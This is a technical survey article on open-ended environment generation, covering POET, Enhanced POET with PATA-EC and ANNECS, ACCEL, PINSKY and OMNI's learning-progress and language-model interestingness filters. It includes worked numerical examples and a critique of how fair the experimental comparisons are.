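# Open-ended environment generation with language models: from POET to OMNI-EPIC and its successors, and what they show about model capabilities

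## Programs that invent their own training tasks

In open-ended environment generation, a program invents tasks, trains or tests an AI system on them, and uses the results to invent further tasks. Each task comes with an environment, which is a simulated world or problem with rules, a starting state and a way to score what happens in it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much-cited early system that evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. POET changed its courses at random. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, to do much of the inventing.

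### Reinforcement learning, and why fixed tasks run out

Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. An agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward it can expect. In the early work, the policy was a small neural network that controlled a simulated body. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to language models, where the policy is the model's internal parameters, an action is a stretch of text or a call to a software tool, and an observation might be a web page or a program's output.

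An agent learns from a task only while its results on that task vary. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common way of training language models to reason, is a clear example. The model answers the same problem several times, and GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reported that the share of problems the model solved on every attempt kept growing during training, which left fewer useful problems in each batch. The researchers then drew extra problems until each batch held only ones with mixed results. Adding this step raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

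That remedy requires more attempts as the model masters a problem. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the average number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, where *p* is the probability that the model solves the problem. This is three attempts at *p* = 0.5, about ten at 0.9, and about a hundred at 0.99. Once the pool contains no problems that are hard for the model, extra sampling is wasted.

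In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) had a program write new puzzles throughout training instead of using a fixed pool. It chose difficulty settings where the model currently succeeded some of the time. On a task called DICE, their model reached 71.8 in a long run, compared with 33.3 for baselines that had levelled off. This is among their most favourable results because a fixed pool does worst in long runs, but long runs are also the case that matters for anyone who wants learning to continue. The program only chose settings for puzzle types that people had written and did not invent new types.

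Adding more tasks does not always increase learning, either. In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents growing numbers of environments for SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark. Performance levelled off with the original environments and with machine-generated ones, but kept rising with environments that their method had altered to target the particular agent's weaknesses.

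### Stepping stones

If tasks should change as the agent improves, the program needs a way to choose how they change. Picking a hard goal and rewarding every move towards it can fail, as the history of the microwave oven suggests. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, by Stanley and Lehman, recounts that microwave technology was first used to drive radar, in power tubes called magnetrons. Its use for cooking became apparent only in 1946, when Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) points out that rewarding engineers for ever faster food heaters would have been the wrong way to invent the microwave oven. The invention depended on investment in radar, which nobody would have funded as a way to heat food.

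Radar was a stepping stone, meaning a solution to one problem that unforeseeably made it possible to solve another. Open-ended search tries to exploit such solutions. It keeps an archive of what it has found, whether or not the finds have a known further use, and derives new attempts from that archive. It has no final goal. Researchers call a goal deceptive when steady progress towards it leads to a dead end.

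Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this in *Abandoning Objectives* by breeding small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. They compared three rules for choosing which networks reproduced. Goal-directed selection favoured robots that finished close to the exit. Novelty search ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished, measured as the average distance to the nearest end points in the current population and an archive. A control picked parents at random. On a hard maze, with dead ends that led towards the exit, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while goal-directed selection succeeded in 3, no better than random selection, which succeeded in 4.

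Novelty search's advantage depends on how deceptive the problem is. In an easier maze, both methods succeeded every time, but goal-directed selection needed about 56,000 trials on average and novelty search about 18,000. A variant in which Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls is more troubling for open-ended search. Robots could wander off into empty space, and novelty search found the exit in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for goal-directed selection. The robots could finish in endless new places, almost none of which required learning anything about mazes.

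In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) criticize the stepping-stone picture on different grounds. In their view, it describes an agent that replays a whole skill when a similar situation comes up, rather than one that takes skills apart and recombines the pieces, and it does not guarantee efficient learning. Their argument is theoretical and does not overturn the maze result, but it is relevant to how well a skill from one generated world should be expected to transfer to a very different one.

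### Learnable and interesting

A generator, the part of a system that invents tasks, needs a filter. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) requires a new task to be learnable, meaning neither too hard nor too easy for the agent at its current level, and interesting, meaning worthwhile and sufficiently novel.

Learnability is the easier of the two to estimate. The simplest method is to set success thresholds by hand. POET, for instance, keeps a new course only if current agents score between a hand-picked minimum and maximum. Another estimate is learning progress, or how fast the agent's success on a task is changing. A third is regret, the gap between the best score known to be achievable on a task and the agent's score.

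Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turned to regret because two simpler ways of generating environments kept failing. Walls placed at random rarely form anything like a maze. A designer program that earns reward whenever the agent fails soon learns to wall off the goal completely. So they trained a second agent alongside the learner and rewarded the designer for the difference between them:

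regret = (second agent's score) − (learner's score)

In an impossible maze, both agents score zero, so the designer gets no reward. It gets a reward only for mazes that the second agent can solve but the learner cannot yet.

Calculating true regret requires the best possible score, which is rarely available, so later systems used approximations. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two popular ones on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator. One showed no correlation with how learnable a level was, and the other showed only a weak one. Agents were spending much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The paper proposed scoring each level by *p*(1 − *p*) instead, where *p* is the agent's success rate. This multiplies the chance of a success to learn from by the room left for improvement. Faro and colleagues use an easily computed form of regret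 for language models. They start with 1 if the model solved the problem at least once, or 0 if it never did, and subtract its success rate. For eight attempts at a task, the two scores are as follows.

| Successes out of 8 | Regret (Faro and colleagues) | Learnability (Rutherford and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

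Both scores filter out tasks that are impossible or already mastered. Among the rest, regret favours tasks the model has only just managed to solve, while learnability favours those it solves half the time. Chance can inflate both scores. An agent that has to guess coin tosses will show a regret of about 0.5 and the maximum learnability indefinitely, even though there is nothing to learn. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to regret and prefer learning progress, which would settle at zero for the coin tosses.

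Choosing levels by regret can stall learning even when regret is calculated exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) showed that once an agent has reduced its worst-case regret as far as possible, a designer that maximizes regret keeps choosing levels where regret cannot be reduced further, instead of levels where the agent could still improve.

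None of these numbers measures whether a task is worth learning. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly different configurations, each of them learnable and technically new. Researchers have written many formulas for novelty or curiosity, but these tend to fail because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The maze without outer walls is an example. Originally, people supplied this judgement. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* recounts how visitors to the website Picbreeder bred images by picking the ones they liked, and how novelty search replaced their taste with a distance measure. Zhang and colleagues proposed restoring the judgement with a language model, which they call a model of interestingness.

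### Any possible environment

The ambition behind much of this work comes from Clune. In 2019 he urged researchers to shift a substantial part of their investment from assembling general AI piece by piece to building an AI-generating algorithm, one that learns how to produce general AI. It would search for network architectures, search for learning algorithms, and automatically generate learning environments. Clune thought the last of these three parts was the least understood and probably the hardest.

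Clune thinks both routes are worth pursuing, and gives two reasons for the AI-generating one. First, learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning, most clearly in computer vision. Second, biological evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced general intelligence once, without aiming for it, as organisms opened up niches for other organisms. In Clune's view, competition has this effect only if the world changes too, since no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

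Clune allows for generating environments with a particular skill in mind, and expects this "target-task approach" to work when the agent has only a little way to go. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), for example, agents trained directly on the hardest environment failed to learn an effective policy, while agents that first worked through a generated sequence of easier ones succeeded. But Clune thinks a target gives no guidance when the goal is as remote as general intelligence. Breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests would make no progress, because every bacterium scores the same.

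An open-ended generator can produce only the environments that its format can express. A list of gap widths and stump heights cannot describe a door or a game of chess. Clune calls a format "Darwin Complete" if it can express any possible learning environment, by analogy with Turing-complete programming languages, which can express any computation. Clune suggested a neural network that outputs environments as a candidate. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) instead uses ordinary program code, which could in principle specify any world that a computer can simulate. The working system wrote code for only one physics simulator, so it did not achieve Darwin completeness. Faldor and colleagues also acknowledge that a space containing every environment consists mostly of trivial, redundant or hopelessly difficult ones, and that a search through it may never finish.

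Language models looked useful for inventing tasks because they can write code for both a world and its reward rule, and they have absorbed many judgements from human text about what is worth doing. Neither ability is reliable. OMNI-EPIC gives the model up to five rounds to repair compilation errors, then abandons the task if the code still fails. Huang and colleagues note that developers who generate environments with language models have to produce more than they need and filter heavily, and still cannot be sure that the environments and their scoring code are correct. The approach also departs from Clune's original picture of an algorithm that starts from scratch, because a generator trained on human writing starts with stepping stones that humans have already found. That presumably saves a huge amount of computation, but it may also keep the search close to things people have already thought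 of.

### Capabilities, and what makes one unexpected

"Capability" can refer to three things in this literature. An *acquired skill* is one that the agent gained by training on the generated tasks. Testing for it requires comparing the agent before and after training. *Generator skill* is the ability to invent new tasks that are valid and suitable. Testing for it requires checking that the tasks work and are not copies. A *revealed skill* is one that a model already had and that a generated task only exposed. Testing for it requires evaluating the model without training it.

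It is often hard to tell whether training gave a language model a new skill or revealed one it already had. *DAPO* reports a model whose score on AIME 2024 rose from near zero to 50%, but uses the phrase "activating the base model's reasoning capability", which suggests that the skill was already there. GRPO gives this reading some support, because a problem contributes to training only if the model solves it at least once. The model therefore learns directly only from problems it can already solve occasionally. Training on a chain of tasks may still enable it to solve problems that the original model never would have. Distinguishing new skills from revealed ones would require giving the original model many attempts at the final task.

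Calling a result unexpected also requires a comparison, such as a control run without the ingredient under study. In *POET*, Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) trained a walker without letting agents move between courses, and it never found the upright gait that a walker allowed to move had learned on another course. Such a control shows that the ingredient mattered, but not that anyone would have been surprised by the result.

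A result can be called surprising only if there is a recorded prediction to compare it with. In their maze study, Lehman and Stanley described the intuition that novelty search would fail if it compared whole paths instead of just end points, because there would be vastly more possible behaviours. They recorded each robot's position 200 times per run, giving 400 numbers to compare, and novelty search still solved the hard maze with no significant loss of performance. They also suspected, correctly, that novelty search would do worse without outer walls.

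## POET and Enhanced POET: obstacle courses evolved alongside walkers

In a single run, POET evolves obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them. Wang and colleagues built it at Uber AI Labs and tested it on a modified version of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-dimensional benchmark from OpenAI Gym. The walker is a hull on two legs, with a motor at each hip and knee. Ten rangefinders measure the ground ahead, and 14 other readings include speed, joint angles and whether the feet touch the ground. A neural network with about 2,800 weights turns these 24 numbers into four motor commands.

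The walker earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting its hull and using its motors. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. An attempt also ends when the walker reaches the far end of the course, or after 2,000 frames. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230, which requires a reasonably efficient gait.

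A short list of numbers describes each course: the ranges of stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The program draws individual obstacles at random from these ranges and stores the random seed with the list, so it can reproduce each course exactly.

### One pass through the loop

POET starts with a flat course and a walker with random weights. From then on it keeps a population of pairs, each with one course and one walker. It makes new courses, trains every walker on its own course, and tries walkers on each other's courses. In the main experiments, the population was limited to 20 pairs.

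POET can make new courses from an existing one once that course's walker scores at least 200 on it. It copies the course, raises or lowers some of its settings by a fixed step (0.2 for stump height, 0.4 for gap width), and picks a new seed. It makes up to 512 children this way, each with a copy of its parent's walker.

POET rejects most child courses. It runs the inherited walker on each one and keeps only those where the walker scores between 50 and 300. This pass-or-fail test is called the minimal criterion, and POET adapts it from an earlier algorithm by Brant and Stanley. Their algorithm bred mazes alongside maze-solvers and kept a new maze only if some current solver could already get through it. POET also accepts courses that the walker can only partly complete, because it may learn the rest. Since a score of 230 already counts as a solution, the upper limit removes only courses that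 the walker finishes easily.

POET then ranks the remaining children by novelty, the average distance between a child's list of numbers and the five most similar lists among all courses admitted so far, including retired ones. (In one passage, Wang and colleagues describe admitting the lowest-scoring children first, but their pseudocode ranks by novelty.) Working down the ranking, POET tries every current walker on each child, pairs the child with the best one and applies the 50–300 test again, in case the course is trivial for some other walker. It stops after admitting a set number of children. If the population is then too large, POET retires the oldest pairs.

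At regular intervals POET also tries to transfer walkers between existing courses. It tests each walker on every other course, both as it is and after one step of training there. If the best candidate for a course beats the resident walker, a copy of it replaces the resident, and the original keeps training on its own course.

### Evolution strategies

POET trains its walkers with evolution strategies (ES), a method that improves a network by testing random variations of it. From the current weights, θ, ES makes 512 slightly altered copies by adding random noise to every weight. It runs each copy on the course and shifts θ towards the copies that scored well. One step is

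θ(new) = θ + α × (1 / *n*σ) × Σ *E*(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ

where *n* is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise for copy *i*, σ sets the size of the noise, *E* is the score that the copy achieved, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose the network had a single weight, and ES tried two copies with noise of +1 and −1, scaled by σ = 0.1. If they scored 80 and 40, the sum would be (80 × 1) + (40 × −1) = 40. Dividing by *n*σ, which is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, gives 200. This is positive, so the weight goes up. In practice the program replaces the raw scores with ranks, which makes the steps less erratic.

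ES only tests networks close to the current one, which is how it gets stuck. A walker at the edge of a wide gap has earned a little reward for getting there and will lose 100 points if it falls in. If none of its 512 near-copies can clear the gap, those that stop at the edge score best, so each training step makes the walker better at stopping. If the walker can already jump a slightly narrower gap, some of its near-copies will clear the wide one, and ES can build on them. POET supplies ES with such starting points.

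### Taking parts of POET away

Wang and colleagues first checked whether ES could solve POET's courses on its own. They trained new walkers from scratch on three courses that POET had created and solved, each with one type of obstacle. They ran ES five times on each course, for up to 16,000 steps per run. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground and 13.6 on high stumps, whereas POET's walkers had passed 230 on all three. The new walkers had learned to stand still. One stretched a foot down to the bottom of the first gap and balanced there until time ran out. ES did little better on a staircase of oversized steps (24.0) and on a course that mixed gaps and stumps (19.2). It had already done well on this robot's original benchmark, but the obstacles there are much milder.

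A walker that fails a course when trained on it from scratch might only have needed easier courses first. So the researchers built a direct-path curriculum, which starts on flat ground and makes the obstacles bigger in small random increments until they match a chosen target. The walker moves on to the next course whenever it scores 200. The researchers took the targets from courses POET had solved and graded them by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps up to at least 2.4, gaps up to at least 6.0, and roughness of at least 4.5 (1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the benchmark's values). A course that meets one threshold is "challenging", two "very challenging", and all three "extremely challenging". They randomly picked two courses per level from each of three POET runs, for a total of 18 targets, and gave the curriculum five attempts at each.

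The curriculum often solved the challenging targets but failed at the two higher levels. The distance between the target and the closest course it solved grew significantly with each level (p < 0.01). POET also took longer to solve harder courses, averaging 2,178 iterations after creating an extremely challenging course, compared with 638 for a challenging one.

The third control was POET with transfer switched off. Wang and colleagues ran it three times, and it never solved an extremely challenging course. The upright gait mentioned earlier shows what transfer can contribute. On the flat starting course, a walker had learned to shuffle along in a kneeling position. At iteration 400, a copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling. Over several hundred iterations it learned to stand and jump, and at iteration 1,175 POET copied it back to the flat course. Given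 3,000 iterations there, the upright walker scored 349 and the kneeling one 309.

About half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts in each normal run succeeded. Many of these replacements turned out to be mistakes, so useful skills were exchanged less often than that rate suggests.

### A stricter test for transfers

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) made two changes to the algorithm, gave it richer terrain and introduced a new way to measure its progress. The simpler algorithmic change concerns transfer. A walker's score fluctuates as it trains, and in the original POET a brief dip was enough for it to lose its place to any of 19 rivals, each of which had two tries. Under the new rule, a rival has to beat the highest of the resident's last five scores, first as it is and then again after one step of training.

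The success rate of replacement attempts fell from 50.4% to 22.3%. POET still solved courses of the same variety and difficulty, using 79.7% of the original computation, measured in ES steps, because it no longer trained candidates that failed the first test. Removing the training step worked badly, so some walkers evidently match a course well only after a little training on it.

### Novelty as a change in the ranking

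POET's original measure of novelty compares gap widths and stump heights, so it is useless for courses that such measurements can't describe. Wang and colleagues replaced it with Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization (PATA-EC), which compares courses by how well different walkers do on them, regardless of what the courses look like. If the walkers rank differently on a new course, that course probably requires a different skill.

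PATA-EC characterizes a course by running every current and archived walker on it. It clips the scores at a lower and an upper limit, so that all clear failures count the same and so do all easy successes. Then it replaces the scores with ranks, scaled from −0.5 for the worst walker to 0.5 for the best. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of scaled ranks.

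The example below uses five walkers, a flat course and a course with stumps. The scores are invented, and the clipping limits are assumed to be 50 and 300. Walker E keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but gets it over stumps.

| Walker | Flat: score | Clipped | Scaled rank | Stumps: score | Clipped | Scaled rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 300 | 0.5 | 120 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
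| B | 280 | 280 | 0.25 | −30 | 50 | −0.5 | 0.5625 |
| C | 240 | 240 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 150 | 150 | −0.25 | 70 | 70 | −0.25 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 50 | −0.5 | 250 | 250 | 0.5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 1.625, and the distance is the square root of that, about 1.27. The largest possible distance with five walkers is 1.58, when the second course exactly reverses the order. If a slight slope took 40 points off every score on the flat course, the order would stay the same and the distance between the two courses would be zero, although the sloping one is harder. PATA-EC detects changes in how the walkers rank, but it does not detect a change in difficulty that affects them all equally. POET controls difficulty through the minimal criterion.

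As before, a new course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours. Wang and colleagues tested PATA-EC on the original obstacle lists, where it needed 82.4% more computation than the old measure to reach the same variety and difficulty. The test favoured the old measure, which they had designed for exactly those obstacles. Unlike the old measure, PATA-EC also works when courses are described in some other way.

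### Richer terrain and a count of progress

Enhanced POET uses that freedom to generate its terrain with compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs). A CPPN is a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, so running it on every position produces a whole landscape. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutates the network's weights and occasionally adds a node or a connection. The first networks have no hidden nodes and produce flat or sloping ground. Later ones combine functions such as sines and squares into jagged terrain with any degree of detail. PATA-EC needs only the walkers' scores to measure novelty. Comparing the networks' weights would be a poor guide, since two very different networks can produce nearly the same hill. In LLM-POET, one of the descendants that the survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists, a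 language model generates the environments instead.

The courses in a single run became far more varied. In most simulated evolution, one lineage eventually replaces all the others, but the family tree of the first 100 courses in an Enhanced POET run had several deep, nested branches. This is partly because POET retires courses by age and never makes them compete on score.

Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, because variety alone does not show that a run is still producing anything worth solving. A new course counts if it passes the minimal criterion when tested against every walker the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and a walker eventually solves it. This excludes impossible courses and those that an old walker already finds trivial. OMNI-EPIC later adapted the measure as ANNECS-OMNI.

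By this measure, the original POET kept pace with Enhanced POET at first, then levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET was still climbing at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to master. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the original format running out of new obstacles. That is plausible, but they changed the algorithm and the terrain together, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. They expect Enhanced POET to level off eventually too, because this walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

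### Fifteen targets

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with direct training, this time on the new terrain. From each of five Enhanced POET runs, they picked three solved courses, taking the one with the lowest initial score from the first tenth of the run, the middle and the last tenth. They trained new walkers on these 15 targets with ES and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They tried each optimizer both directly on the target and with a hand-made curriculum that began with flat ground and raised it to the target's full height in 50 equal steps. Each combination got five attempts per target, for a total of 300 runs.

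The controls could solve early courses, but did significantly worse than POET on courses from later in the runs. Neither optimizer solved any of the late courses through direct training. Wang and colleagues call it intriguing that the same ES can solve them as part of POET.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The fairness of that comparison depends partly on how much computation the controls received. In 2020, they received as many simulation steps as POET had used on the target, its direct ancestors and the transfer attempts into them. That total excluded the steps POET used on the rest of the population, which held up to 40 courses at a time, any of which might have produced a useful walker. Excluding them is fair if the goal is to solve many courses, because the other branches produced other solutions, but someone who wants one particular course solved still has to run all of POET, which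 took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

The 2019 test of direct ES used a fixed limit of 16,000 steps instead of a budget matched to POET's. The limit was reasonable, because the main POET runs lasted 25,200 iterations and no line of descent in them could have had many more than 25,200 steps.

A more serious weakness is that all the targets came from courses POET had already solved, so its success rate was 100% before the comparison began. Any search method that depends partly on luck will look good when it is judged only on its own successes. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the 50 direct runs on late courses produced no solutions. But the size of POET's advantage on courses not chosen this way is unknown. A cleaner test would fix the targets in advance, but POET is badly suited to that because it cannot aim at a target.

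The experiment comparing POET with and without transfer largely avoids this problem. Both versions invented their own courses, and Wang and colleagues measured how well each set covered 3,000 other courses, sampled evenly from the three difficulty levels. The version with transfer covered them significantly better. The evidence that transfer helps POET is therefore sounder than the evidence that direct training cannot succeed, although it rests on only three runs of each version.

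The point at which direct training fails also depends on the optimizer. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) compared several optimizers on a maze where a robot has to visit seven stepping stones in the right order. NEAT reached about five on average, and two other evolutionary methods reached about three. Both reinforcement learning methods, including PPO, got stuck at the first. ES and PPO are only two of the many optimizers that could have been tried on POET's courses, and the two hand-made curricula are also a small sample of the possible ones.

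Transfer between walkers was essential to POET, but not every system that builds its own curriculum needs it. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, a system from a different group that was tested in the same walking domain. Like POET, ACCEL makes new courses by editing earlier ones, but it keeps courses with high estimated regret instead of using score limits and novelty. It trains a single walker on all of them with PPO, so there is no transfer between walkers, yet it also produced a growing number of extremely challenging courses. A single walker that trains on every course may carry its skills from one to the next.

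Building on earlier courses helped in these experiments. On randomly drawn extremely challenging courses, ACCEL's walker succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% and 2% for two methods that did not edit earlier courses. ACCEL's walker also did far better than those two methods on the milder standard benchmark, but a walker that Parker-Holder and colleagues trained with PPO on that benchmark alone did about as well, scoring 239 to ACCEL's 236.

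ACCEL also used far less simulation than POET. Parker-Holder and colleagues put its 2.07 billion frames at less than 0.5% of POET's total in one place and less than 0.05% in another. The first figure looks right. POET's main runs trained 20 walkers for 25,200 iterations each, with 512 trials per iteration of up to 2,000 frames each. That comes to up to about 516 billion frames before counting transfers, and 2.07 billion is 0.4% of that. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) also gives the figure as less than 0.5%.

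### Beyond the walker

Much of the follow-up work uses the same robot, so it does little to show whether the effect holds elsewhere. *TRACED* (2025), for example, still evolves stumps, pits and stairs for the bipedal walker. In an early exception, *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020) adapted POET to two simple video games and named the result PINSKY. In a game modelled on Zelda, the player must carry a key to a door while avoiding monsters. Direct optimization failed on levels from late in the run, as it had with the walker. In Solarfox, where the player collects coins under fire, direct optimization solved even the levels the researchers considered hard. With so few runs per game, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that POET's advantage depends on the domain.

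The minimal criterion also had to change, because rewards in these games are sparse and a range of scores no longer identifies levels of suitable difficulty. Dharna and colleagues instead counted a level as too easy if a player making random moves could win it, and too hard if a standard planning algorithm could not.

Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, later sorted the Zelda levels into types by features such as the number of monsters and the distance to the key. Most transfers were between levels of the same type, but in the runs that used the minimal criterion, between 39% and 75% of the solved levels had received a player from a level of a different type. The researchers conclude that these levels required such transfers, but they did not test whether the levels would have stayed unsolved without them. They tested the minimal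 criterion more directly. In two runs without it, the levels became much more alike and the system solved a smaller share of them.

### What the walkers learned

POET's walkers have acquired skills, as defined earlier, because they all descend from networks with random weights. Those skills are also narrow. When Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from one Enhanced POET run on each of its first 80 courses, most did poorly away from their own course, even on courses from earlier in the run, which tended to be easier. POET stores each course's seed, so a walker trains and is tested on the same layout and could adapt to it specifically. Parker-Holder and colleagues recreated six of POET's hardest settings but drew a new layout for every attempt. ACCEL's walkers succeeded between 0% and 12% of the time, depending on the setting. Nobody has reported how POET's own walkers would do when the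 layout changes with each attempt.

Wang and colleagues describe walkers that cross ground as irregular as a dried lava flow and brace for landing after a long fall, and they write that such skills sometimes exceed "what we might even expect possible". They published no prediction of what a walker would be able to cross, so we can't compare these skills with what they expected. The broader result, that a branching search would solve courses that direct training could not, was the hypothesis they set out to test in 2019.

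## OMNI: a language model decides which tasks are worth learning

POET used formulas to keep its courses varied. OMNI replaces them with a language model that judges which tasks are worth learning. Zhang built OMNI with colleagues including Lehman, Stanley and Clune, who had also worked on POET. In its first two experiments, OMNI chooses from a long list of tasks in a world that people had already built, rather than inventing new ones.

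OMNI addresses the problem of designing a curriculum, the rule for choosing which task an agent practises next. A curriculum based on learning progress excludes mastered and impossible tasks, but it leaves an endless supply of trivial variants. An agent that can collect one piece of wood can learn to collect two, then three, then four, and its success rate will change on each task in turn. Hand-written novelty formulas do not solve this, because tasks with only superficial differences can still score as novel.

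### Measuring learning progress

OMNI takes its estimate of learnability from *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI project that trained a Minecraft agent to fetch any of 107 items on command, from dirt to diamond armour. The project tracked changes in the agent's success rate because the rate itself can be misleading. For example, jungle planks can only be collected in a jungle, so if the agent starts there in 20% of its attempts, its success rate on planks can never exceed 20%. A curriculum based on middling success rates could keep selecting planks even after the agent had nothing left to learn.

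For this calculation, the program regularly tests the agent on every task and keeps a running average of its success rate on each, in which older results gradually count for less. It then smooths this average again to get a second one that changes more slowly. Zhang and colleagues call the two averages *p*(recent) and *p*(gradual). When the agent starts to improve, *p*(recent) rises first, which opens a gap between the two that closes once performance settles.

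Before comparing the averages, the program passes both through a reweighting function that stretches differences at low success rates and shrinks them at high ones:

*f*(*p*) = (1 − *q*)*p* / (*p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*))

With *q* = 0.1, an improvement from 0% to 10% counts as 0.5, while an improvement from 90% to 100% counts as only about 0.01. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that could do many things, so they cared more about a first foothold on a new task than about perfecting an old one. Learning progress is then the absolute difference between the reweighted averages:

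learning progress = |*f*(*p*(recent)) − *f*(*p*(gradual))|

Because the difference is absolute, the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting. When Kanitscheider and colleagues counted only improvements, the agent went through cycles of forgetting. For example, if it got better at collecting saplings, the curriculum sent it to the surface more often. It then improved at other surface tasks, so it spent even more time there and forgot how to mine.

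Their curriculum devotes 90% of practice to roughly the top 20% of tasks by learning progress. With it, the agent learned to obtain 82 items, compared with 17 when the program picked tasks uniformly at random. Most of that gain came from a bonus for picking up items that the agent could not yet reliably obtain, which had already raised the total to about 70. The curriculum added the last dozen. These results come from a single run per method, since each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

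OMNI leaves out the bonus and adds a correction for luck. Some tasks are easy to complete by accident, so Zhang and colleagues measure success relative to an agent that acts at random:

*p*(normalized) = (*p* − *p*(random)) / (1 − *p*(random))

If random actions complete a task 30% of the time and the agent completes it 65% of the time, its normalized success rate is 0.5. The program calculates both averages from these normalized rates.

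### The language model's verdict

The second filter is the model of interestingness. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model worked examples of choosing interesting tasks, told it which tasks the agent could already do well, and asked which of the others people would find interesting to learn next. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as starting with the task that has the highest success rate and setting aside tasks that are uninteresting for an agent already proficient at it. The program multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. A task wrongly judged boring can therefore still be sampled, but very rarely.

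In the invented example below, the agent has nearly mastered collecting wood, is improving quickly at collecting five pieces of wood, and is starting to learn to collect coal. For simplicity, each task's share is proportional to learning progress, whereas the real curriculum weights the top tasks more heavily.

| Task | Recent average | Gradual average | Learning progress | Share of practice | Verdict | Share after verdict |
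|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.015 | 3% | Interesting | 7% |
| Collect 5 wood | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.294 | 59% | Boring | 0.1% |
| Collect coal | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.192 | 38% | Interesting | 93% |

The averages for wood and coal have both moved by 0.10, but after reweighting, coal's learning progress is about 13 times as large as wood's. Learning progress alone would still give most of the practice to collecting five pieces of wood. With the language model's verdict applied, nearly all of the practice goes to coal.

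### Crafter and BabyAI

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent sees a small patch of the map, receives the name of a task and earns one point for completing it. The researchers removed the need to find food and fight enemies, which left 15 tasks of gathering materials and making tools. They treated these 15 as interesting and added 90 boring tasks, which were numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The researchers used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to judge which tasks were interesting.

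They ran each method with ten random seeds.

| Method | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 |

Uniform sampling was bound to do badly because 91% of the tasks on the list were impossible by design. Comparing the other two methods is more informative because both could avoid the impossible tasks. The five extra interesting tasks therefore came from the language model's judgments.

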